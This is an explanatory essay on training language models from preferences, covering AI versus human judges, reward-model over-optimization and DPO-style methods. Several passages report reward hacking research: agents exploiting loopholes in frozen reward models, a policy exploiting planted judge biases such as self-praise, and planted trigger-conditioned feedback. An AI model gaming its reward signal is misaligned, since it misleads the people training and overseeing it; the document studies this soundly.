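Lambert reports that developers still commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Many ask people whether one response is slightly or much better than the other, then discard that distinction before training. People can also give judgments in one form while the reward model learns from another. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated research hypotheses, and the researchers turned each scientist's ratings into pairs to train reward models. The best model predicted the scientists' preferences about 61% of the time.

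Comparisons are therefore a convenient format with some advantages, but reward learning doesn't depend on them. There is the least evidence about how consistently real people give each kind of judgment, which is the consideration that first persuaded researchers to use comparisons.

### People against a perfect judge in 2017

The second claim is that the judges should be people. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared their human judges with a program that always selected the clip with the higher true reward.

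On the simulated robots, 700 human comparisons were as useful as 350 to 700 of the program's. People did better than the program on one task, teaching a four-legged robot called Ant to move. The instructions had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons did as well as the same number from the program or slightly worse. Often they did only about as well as 40% fewer comparisons from the program. Possible reasons include the contractors' mistakes, disagreements between them and their uneven pace of work. Human comparisons did better in Enduro because a learner that explores at random seldom passes another car, and people rewarded any progress toward passing one. They did worse in Qbert, perhaps because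 short clips of the game are confusing.

These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the program's results are averages of three or five runs. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback. Still, the reward model and the policy could clearly be trained without a person supplying the labels.

The program could replace people only because it had access to the true reward. When nobody can write down the reward as a formula, a substitute judge has to predict what people would prefer, and language models were the first plausible candidates for this role.

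### Constitutional AI: a model compares responses for harm

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced people with a language model for part of the judging. They wanted an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. People wrote 16 short principles, called a constitution, and a model applied them. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

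Training had two stages. The first used imitation:

1. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest.
2. The model answered, criticized its own answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. It repeated this up to four times.
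3. A fresh model learned to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage was close to the 2017 recipe:

1. The new model wrote two responses to each of the harmful prompts.
2. A separate feedback model received the conversation, both responses and one principle, in the form of a multiple-choice question. The probabilities that it gave to options A and B became the label. If it gave A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, the reward model learned from those numbers and not from a simple win for A.
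3. The researchers trained a reward model on these 182,831 comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the policy against the reward model.

The comparisons, the reward model and the policy optimization all remained. The only change was that AI replaced people in judging harm. AI supplied about 57% of the comparisons, and people still supplied all of those about helpfulness.

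Crowdworkers then talked to the finished models and compared their responses. They found the new models significantly less harmful than models trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness.

However, this test didn't isolate the effect of using AI judges instead of human ones. For the human labels, the researchers had asked people only to choose the less harmful response, which led them to reward evasive answers. In the final evaluation, they told workers to prefer responses that explained the problem over evasive ones. The AI-trained models also started from the model produced by the first stage of training, while the others started from a plain language model. Some of the improvement probably came from better instructions and a better starting point. A reward model built on AI labels also had familiar weaknesses. After too much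 training, the policy became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### RLAIF: a direct test of the judge

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran a fairer test the next year in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained policies on the same pairs of responses with either human or AI labels. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The AI labels came from a large version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, while the policy and the reward model were much smaller versions. Language models tend to favor a response because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers had the labeling model judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

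They also tried direct RLAIF, a more radical version that uses no comparisons and trains no reward model. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm prompts an ordinary language model to rate each response from 1 to 10, then averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the score is 7.5. The algorithm then rescales the score to between −1 and 1.

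People compared the results, and each figure is how often they preferred the first model named. The "starting model" is the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Models compared | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels vs. starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels vs. starting model | 71% | 63% |
| AI labels vs. human labels | 50% | 52% |
| AI labels from a small labeler vs. starting model | 68% | Not reported |
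| Direct scoring by a small model vs. starting model | 74% | 66% |

The differences between human and AI labels in the table aren't statistically significant. On a third task, avoiding harmful responses, people rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained with AI labels, compared with 76% from the model trained with human labels and 64% from the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

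The AI labels for summaries agreed with the human labels 78% of the time, while earlier research had found that people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. The comparison makes the AI look slightly better than it was, because the researchers kept only examples where the human judge was confident. Larger AI labelers agreed with people more often, from 63% for the smallest to 78% for the largest, which suggests that today's much more capable models would do better than those of 2023.

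Direct scoring did at least as well as the version with a trained reward model. When both used the same small model as the judge, people preferred the summaries from direct scoring 60% of the time. This may be because the reward model was an imperfect copy of the labeler, or because it had learned from the starting model's responses and became outdated as the policy changed. For helpful dialogue, the scoring model was an exact copy of the policy's starting point, so the policy improved without learning from a better model.

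A common criticism of AI feedback is that many of its gains come from using a judge much stronger than the policy, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites work suggesting this. The results with small judges show that a stronger judge isn't always necessary, though they cover only two fairly simple tasks. The same survey describes a study in which AI feedback made responses less harmful but sometimes less correct. The researchers recommended combining it with human feedback. Lee and colleagues tried one way of combining the two and found no improvement over human feedback alone.

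AI labels have since become ordinary research data. Whitfill and Slocum also used UltraFeedback for one of their experiments. Developers have extended the idea to models that write out their judgments or grade responses against a checklist. Some people still defend human labels where mistakes have serious consequences. Lee and colleagues themselves say that carefully trained human experts should remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

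### Is AI judgment still human judgment?

A defender of the human part of the bet can reply that a model's judgments still depend on people. A language model learns to judge from text that people wrote, and in Constitutional AI people also wrote the rules. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes both kinds of influence. People choose the principles, and the model's judgment of whether a response is harmful draws on how people used the word "harmful" in its training text.

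This is right as a claim about causes, since none of these judges could exist without an enormous amount of human writing. But the policy also learned from the same kind of text before anyone gave it feedback. If learning from human text is enough to make a judgment human, then almost anything a language model produces is human data, and no experiment could show that human data was unnecessary. The 2017 researchers meant, more narrowly, that people would look at what the system did and say which behavior they preferred.

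It is also unclear whose judgment the reward model inherits. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models had different values even when the source and amount of preference data were the same. It traces the differences to the original language models, both of which had learned from human text. A developer who uses human labelers can at least say who they were, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that preferences labeled by AI trace back to the labeling model and no longer to a sample of people.

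The Llama and Gemma result also suggests that a reward model's scores aren't purely human even when people supplied every comparison, because the reward model may keep some of the values of the language model it is built on. Replacing human labelers with AI ones therefore increases an existing dependence on language models.

The constitution is a better reason to keep the word "human", because people write it to guide the system. But Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and said that a wider group should rewrite them for real use. Asking more people may not settle the matter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about, and may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". The same paper raises similar doubts about human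 comparisons.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) brings human comparisons back at an earlier stage, when the rules are being written. Its method derives a constitution from people's comparisons, the reasons they gave for them, and their general statements about how AI should behave. People preferred this constitution to one derived without the reasons or general statements. A model can then apply the rules to far more responses than people could read.

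The inheritance argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the original. People still supply the language and standards that AI judges use, but they no longer have to compare outputs one pair at a time. People also judged the finished models in both the Constitutional AI and RLAIF experiments, and their comparisons are the main evidence that the AI labels worked.

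## What a separate reward model adds to the data

Most of the experiments that replaced human judges still used a separate network, the reward model, to turn judgments into scores. The bet may have been about this network instead of the human data. Its parameters are separate from the policy's, and developers fit them to judgments before or during the policy's training.

Like a reward model, a fixed metric can score outputs that nobody has judged, but it doesn't learn from anyone's judgments. BLEU, for example, rates a machine translation by how many short runs of words it shares with human translations. Leike and colleagues call such metrics poor proxies for real performance and say optimizing them directly produces degenerate results. A reward model can learn from people's objections to a translation that BLEU rates highly.

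A value function, by contrast, estimates how much reward will follow from an action in the long run, given how the policy behaves afterward. The agent in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used both a reward model and a value function. The reward model assigned an immediate reward based on the screen, while a second network estimated the total future reward of each possible joystick move. Walking toward a key might earn no reward now but have a high value, because picking up the key will earn one. The agent also has to relearn the value function when the rewards change.

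### The arithmetic of scarce judgments

The most obvious use of a reward model is to extend a few human judgments to behavior that no one has judged. Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent for 50 million steps and collected 5,500 human comparisons. Each comparison showed two 25-step clips, so people saw at most 5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total.

The clips run at 15 steps per second, so 50 million steps is about 930 hours of play. At the minimum wage the researchers assumed, paying someone to watch all of it would have cost about $6,700 for one game. The comparisons took about five hours and cost $36.

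The reduction in hours is nearly 200-fold, less than the factor of roughly a thousand that the researchers gave. Their figure is for the number of interactions, and it depends on what counts as an interaction. The agent took about 9,000 steps for every comparison, the length of about 360 clips.

### Scores for what the policy does now

Reinforcement learning needs scores for on-policy samples, meaning outputs from the current policy. A stored comparison covers only the two outputs that somebody judged. Once the policy changes, it produces outputs that aren't in the dataset, and a reward model can score them immediately.

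Leike and colleagues point out that the learning algorithm also identifies which actions led to a good outcome. A person can therefore prefer one backflip to another without knowing which joint the robot should have moved earlier.

### Does inspecting the reward model reveal what the policy learns?

Leike and colleagues argued for inspecting the learned goal on its own, partly because people could then tell a bad goal from a failure to pursue a good one.

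Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the real one in Atari games. The two matched well in the racing game Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on human judgments matched badly, partly because people had penalized the character's death, which doesn't lower the game's score. The plots helped the researchers separate errors in the learned reward from errors in the agent's play.

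Atari games have a true score to compare a reward model's scores with, but most language tasks don't, so researchers have to look for scores that seem wrong. Lambert argued in *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post in the newsletter Interconnects, that reward models were a neglected way to audit language models, since they return one number for any text. He fed a public reward model a sentence one word at a time. It gave 2.38 to the fragment "I love to walk the dog, what do you" but only 1.30 to the finished question, for no clear reason.

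By 2026 the methods were more systematic. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same comparisons, but the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom". In the paper's own training runs, about 100,000 comparisons mostly closed the gap between the two families, while another developer's pair still had a large gap after more than 630,000. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found six suspicious preferences in a reward model from only 50 pairs of responses, including preferences for padding and prestigious-sounding language. Further training against these preferences improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

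These findings are about reward models, and a policy may not learn everything its reward model scores highly. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) measured this directly by planting feedback that favored certain responses when a document in the prompt contained a trigger. The trigger raised the reward model's score for those responses by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. The effect in the trained policy was only about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17–23% as large. One likely reason is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

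*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added known biases to a language model judge, such as extra credit for responses that praise themselves, and tested four biases on each of two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases, after widely varying amounts of training. In the other two, the researchers suspect that the rewarded behavior was so rare that the policy hadn't found it yet. Even someone who knew the judge's exact bias couldn't have predicted whether or when the policy would exploit it.

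At OpenAI, the discovery went in the opposite direction, with people noticing a habit in the models' answers and then looking for its cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that one source was the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given such metaphors especially high rewards.

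Leike and colleagues had expected some of this. They used the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward model and the goal that the trained agent seems to pursue, and listed poor exploration among its causes. Inspecting the reward model works well for finding possible problems and for explaining a policy's behavior after the fact. The evidence that it can predict that behavior is much weaker.

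### Using the same reward model with a stronger policy

Leike and colleagues also expected developers to benefit from progress in reinforcement learning by plugging a more capable agent into the same setup. But a stronger agent might be better at finding mistakes in the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) briefly tested this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labeled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and they treated its score as the true quality of an output. They then optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model.

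The larger policy started out better than the smaller one and improved less. But it exploited the reward model's errors to about the same extent, and its true quality peaked after almost the same amount of change from the starting policy. This is encouraging for reusing a reward model, though the evidence covers only two policy sizes. The researchers also warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the pattern may not hold for models that are.

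### What happened when the judgments stopped

A reward model can score any behavior, including behavior unlike any in its training data. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem in 2017 when they tested their method with one feature removed at a time. Normally, they collected 500 comparisons on an untrained Atari agent and spread the rest over the training run. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 so that new judgments carried enough weight. In one of the tests, they instead collected 5,000 comparisons at the start and none afterward.

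The results were poor. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part sometimes led to bizarre behavior. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots forever. An untrained player misses the ball often and seldom wins a point, which may be why the reward model learned more about losing points than about scoring them.

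Human error can't explain this, because a program with access to the true score made all the comparisons in this test. Its labels were correct but were about the wrong behavior.

In a version that should have been easier, Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations by an expert player, collecting up to 6,800 comparisons per game throughout training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Because this reward model had already learned from judgments of skilled play, the new agent might have been expected to learn faster.

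An agent trained against a frozen reward model didn't do significantly better than the original agents in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the agent found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward climbed dramatically while its actual score collapsed. The original agents had trained against a reward model that was still learning. When they began to exploit a loophole, clips of the behavior came up for comparison, and the next update could close the loophole. Their scores sometimes dipped too, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

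### How far can a policy push a fixed score?

Researchers call this over-optimization, which means raising a learned score so far that true quality falls. Gao and colleagues studied it in language models. They measured how far the policy had moved using the KL divergence, which is the average over the policy's own responses of log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], the quantity in the penalty described earlier. Their formulas use d, the square root of this divergence.

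One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score. True quality then follows

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

With reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

In both formulas, α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the improvement reverses. Their values differ between the two methods and between reward models.

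Suppose, only for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. Keeping the best of about 6 responses gives a d of 1 and improves true quality by 0.75. Keeping the best of about 150 gives a d of 2 and the peak improvement of 1. Keeping the best of 22,000 gives a d of 3, and the improvement falls back to 0.75 even though the learned score has risen the whole way. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

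Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall on their own. Suppose the learned score is true quality plus noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing high scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so half of any gain in the score is real. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

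Larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons were more robust to overoptimization, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, such as DPO.

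Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. The best achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Optimizing harder therefore helps only until K reaches about log M. After that, the data are the limit, and more optimization risks making things worse.

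The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. The researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and this 500-fold increase raises √log M only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The formula matched their results closely, although a plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest reward model. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and in their tests they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one. All the comparisons also came from that policy, so the result describes the limits of data collected in advance.

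### Fresh comparisons in each round

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate what fresh judgments would add. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes

(d/k) × [α − β × log(d/k)]

Adding up the k rounds gives the original formula plus β × d × log k. Fresh judgments therefore help more the further the policy moves from its starting point, but each extra round adds less than the one before.

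Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small language models, again with a larger reward model in place of people. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the larger model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model. With the first round's reward model alone, true quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended up below zero on their scale. By the fourth round, true quality stayed positive even at much larger divergences. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

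Training on the comparisons from all four rounds together worked best, partly because there was more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round also prevented the collapse, with no more comparisons than the first reward model had, so it mattered that the comparisons covered the policy's current behavior. Timing also mattered, because policies that had already over-optimized badly were hard to rescue, and it was safer to restart each round from the original policy.

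A reward model trained once can be useful if the policy doesn't move too far, because true quality rises before it falls as the policy is optimized against it. InstructGPT, which followed the 2017 recipe, improved even though Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons before reinforcement learning began. It started from a model that could already write, and a penalty kept it close to that model. The agents of 2017 started from random behavior and had to learn behavior quite different from what people saw in the first clips. A reward model trained once wasn't enough for them, and Christiano and colleagues concluded at the time that human feedback has to be interwoven with reinforcement learning. So if the bet was on a separate reward model, it was on one that people would keep correcting.

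## Direct preference optimization: is the reward model removed or only hidden?

*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a way to train a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning. But the subtitle suggests that the reward model is still there in some form, and the derivation supports both the reading that it was removed and the reading that it is only hidden.

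### From a reward to a policy

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF for language models, a high reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy ρ:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The average is over the responses y that the policy π writes to a prompt x. Without the penalty, the best policy would always write the response with the highest reward. With it, the best policy is

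π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log[π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β × log Z(x)

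Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* maximizes the objective.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. RLHF avoids calculating Z(x) by using reinforcement learning to move the policy toward the optimum.

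### From comparisons to a policy

Rafailov and colleagues found another way around Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β × log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × log[π\*(A|x) / ρ(A|x)] − β × log[π\*(B|x) / ρ(B|x)])

Here σ is the logistic function. The reward has disappeared, and only the probabilities of the two policies remain. DPO puts the policy in training in place of π* and adjusts it to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. If w is the preferred response and l the rejected one, the loss is

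loss = −log σ(β × log[π(w|x) / ρ(w|x)] − β × log[π(l|x) / ρ(l|x)])

The quantity β × log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] is called the implicit reward. Training makes w more likely relative to l, with a larger update when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting, the language model can degenerate.

### An example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and 75% of people prefer A to B.

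With a separate reward model, training first finds the score gap for which σ(gap) is 0.75, which is ln 3, or about 1.1. The best policy then favors A by odds of exp(ln 3 / 0.1) = 3^10 = 59,049 to 1.

With DPO, the reference probabilities cancel, and training moves the policy toward σ(0.1 × log[π(A) / π(B)]) = 0.75. This requires 0.1 × log[π(A) / π(B)] to equal ln 3, so the odds of A over B are again 59,049 to 1.

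A quarter of people prefer B, yet this policy almost never produces it, because β is small. The effect is the same with either method, and if β were 1, both would end at odds of 3 to 1. However, the two methods give the same policy only at the optimum, and reinforcement learning may stop well before reaching it.

### The case for each reading

In practice, DPO has no separate reward model. Developers train one network on a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy generates no responses during training. Each comparison requires only four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference policy. Lambert notes that developers can calculate the reference policy's numbers in advance, which halves the peak memory needed. Developers used a separate reward model mainly to score responses outside the dataset, which DPO never does during training.

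Mathematically, the reward model is still there. Lambert says people often miss that DPO "is learning a reward model at its core". The DPO loss is the ordinary reward model loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score, and the Bradley-Terry assumption hasn't changed. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward's form can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. After training, anyone with the trained model and the reference model can score any response.

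An implicit reward doesn't prove much, though. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) points out that every language model defines one. Even a model trained only to imitate text has one, relative to some reference model. The claim that DPO hides a reward model is more interesting if the implicit reward can do what a reward model does, such as rank responses that nobody has compared.

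### Ranking new responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained a separate reward model and DPO's implicit one on the same comparisons. The two did about equally well on new examples from the same dataset. On other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in more than 90% of the experiments. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

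The difference affected further training. Lin and colleagues took a small model trained with DPO, labeled its new responses with either the separate reward model or the implicit reward, and ran DPO again. The model initially beat GPT-4 on 10.1% of a set of instructions, after adjusting for length. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with labels from the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

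To find the cause, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same data, with the same loss and the same initial language model. The two models differed only in how they calculated the score. The separate reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit one uses the probabilities of the exact words.

In one experiment, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained a separate reward model and an implicit one to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the separate reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit one got only about 2% right. Random guessing would have got 50%, so the implicit model was ranking nearly every pair backward. One reason is that the probabilities of all possible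 next words must add up to 100%, so making "yes" more likely at some point in a response can make "certainly" less likely there, even though they mean the same thing.

The results were less extreme on UltraFeedback, the dataset of AI feedback mentioned earlier. These are averages over six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters:

| Responses to rank | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
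|---|---|---|
| New examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did better on math and code, so it isn't simply a worse reward model. Razin and colleagues don't have a full explanation for this.

They did rule out one popular explanation for the implicit reward's weaknesses, that a DPO policy has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They tested this with a puzzle much like Leike and colleagues' example of finding a round trip through every city. The implicit reward distinguished valid trips from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the separate reward model, even though the same network couldn't write a single valid trip.

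This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a trillion to one in ten billion, its implicit reward rises by 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46, but the policy will still almost never write it. This is good evidence for the "hidden" reading, because the network has learned to judge answers in a way that its outputs don't show.

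### Over-optimization without a separate score

If over-optimization happened only when a policy exploited a separate reward model, DPO should not over-optimize. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open whether it does, but noticed that one of their models got slightly worse late in training.

A year later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* answered it, with Rafailov again as first author. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, the summaries got better and then worse, much as they do with a separate reward model. When the penalty was weak, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the data. Larger models were less affected.

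The cause is partly different from the one in RLHF, where Gao and colleagues blamed the reward model for scoring unfamiliar responses too highly. DPO doesn't score unfamiliar responses during training, but its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the compared responses, so it does little to control the probability of other responses.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy assigns equal probability to the first two. One judge prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also assigns equal probability to the first two, whether it produces each of them half the time or produces the third almost every time.

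A less extreme version of this happens in ordinary training. Suppose the preferred response's probability falls from 10% to 5%, while the rejected one's falls from 10% to 0.1%. The loss improves because the preferred response is now 50 times as likely as the rejected one. But 14.9 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, which may be better or worse than either. Lambert notes that the practical effect of such drops isn't well understood. The 2024 experiments suggest that some drop in probability is normal and happens even while quality is improving early on, before quality starts to fall.

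In RLHF, the policy would write some of these other responses during training, where the reward model might score them badly and the penalty would apply to them directly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show that DPO's built-in penalty approximates the real one only while the policy is near the reference policy, so it becomes less effective as the policy moves away, when it matters most. They reduced the problem by giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy had become more likely to write. The more direct remedy is to sample new responses from the policy, but these have to be judged, often by a separate reward model.

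### IPO: replacing the Bradley-Terry model

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023, partly because of how DPO handles one-sided judgments. If everyone prefers A to B, or the dataset contains only one judgment of the pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the odds in favor of A grow, whatever the value of β. This happens because no finite score gap gives a probability of 100%. A separate reward model has the same problem in principle. But *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts their argument that fitting a reward model in practice helps keep the policy from becoming so extreme, and that DPO loses this protection.

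IPO instead maximizes the chance that the policy's response beats one from a fixed policy, with the usual penalty. Its loss is

loss = (log[π(w|x) / ρ(w|x)] − log[π(l|x) / ρ(l|x)] − 1/(2β))²

In the example with two responses, β is 0.1, so each judgment pulls the log-odds toward 5 in favor of the response that won. Three quarters of the judgments favor A and one quarter favor B, so the best compromise is 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5. That gives odds of about 12 to 1, compared with 59,049 to 1 for DPO. Even if everyone preferred A, the odds would reach only about 148 to 1.

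IPO doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, so it can also handle circular preferences, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities.

IPO's derivation still includes a reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies it as the chance that a response beats one drawn at random from the reference policy. In the example, A has a reward of 0.625 and B has 0.375. (Each is compared with itself half the time, which counts as an even chance.) The odds stay moderate because this reward is always between 0 and 1. It is also less like a free-standing goal, because it depends on the reference policy.

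In the 2024 experiments, IPO was less prone to over-optimization than DPO, and the largest model showed little or no over-optimization. But IPO doesn't solve the problem of unjudged responses. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), both methods control only the relative probability of two responses and don't keep each one's probability near its original value.

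### SimPO: dropping the reference policy

DPO can rank a pair correctly and still leave the policy more likely to write the worse response. Suppose the worse response is 1,000 times as likely as the better one before training and 10 times as likely afterward. The implicit reward favors the better response because its probability relative to the worse one has risen a hundredfold.

*SimPO* (2024) deals with this by removing the reference policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives its reward as

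r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y|x)

where |y| is the length of the response in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. SimPO keeps a version of the Bradley-Terry model but subtracts a fixed margin from the score gap, so the preferred response has to win by more.

The case that the reward model is only hidden is weaker for SimPO. A SimPO policy still gives every response a score, but that score is only the average log-probability of the response's tokens, multiplied by a constant. DPO's derivation does not apply because it relies on a penalty for leaving the reference policy, which SimPO omits.

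Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to both methods in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They argue that these rewards measure how likely a response is rather than how good it is. The rewards also give every token equal weight, although a bad opening can spoil everything after it. When the researchers cut both responses in each pair to the length of the shorter one, so that the openings counted for more, DPO's length-adjusted score on a test of instruction-following rose from 12.9% to 24.7% for one model, but only from 78.4% to 79.7% for a stronger one.

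### A separate network with no reward

Researchers had trained policies on preferences without a reward model before DPO, as the methods from 2012 show. In January 2023, An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, did this for simulated robots. They doubted that a person's preference between two clips reflects a sum of rewards over every step, since people may notice only part of a clip. Their method therefore measures the average distance d between the actions in a clip and what the policy would do. If the judge prefers A to B, training maximizes

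log[exp(−d(A)) / (exp(−d(A)) + exp(−λ × d(B)))]

If λ were 1, the policy could move equally far from both clips without lowering its score, much as DPO can make both responses less likely. An and colleagues set λ below 1 to discourage this.

This method had only 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, so it also trained a second network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and used that network to label many more pairs. Removing the reward is different from removing the separate model, because the second network here never assigns a reward, while DPO has an implicit reward but no second network to produce it.

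### What survives in implicit form

Like a separate reward model, a model trained with DPO can learn from comparisons to score new responses, though its rankings depend more on exact wording. Developers can use those scores to label data for another round of training. But they can't rely on DPO to prevent over-optimization, and ordinary DPO training doesn't score the responses the policy currently generates.

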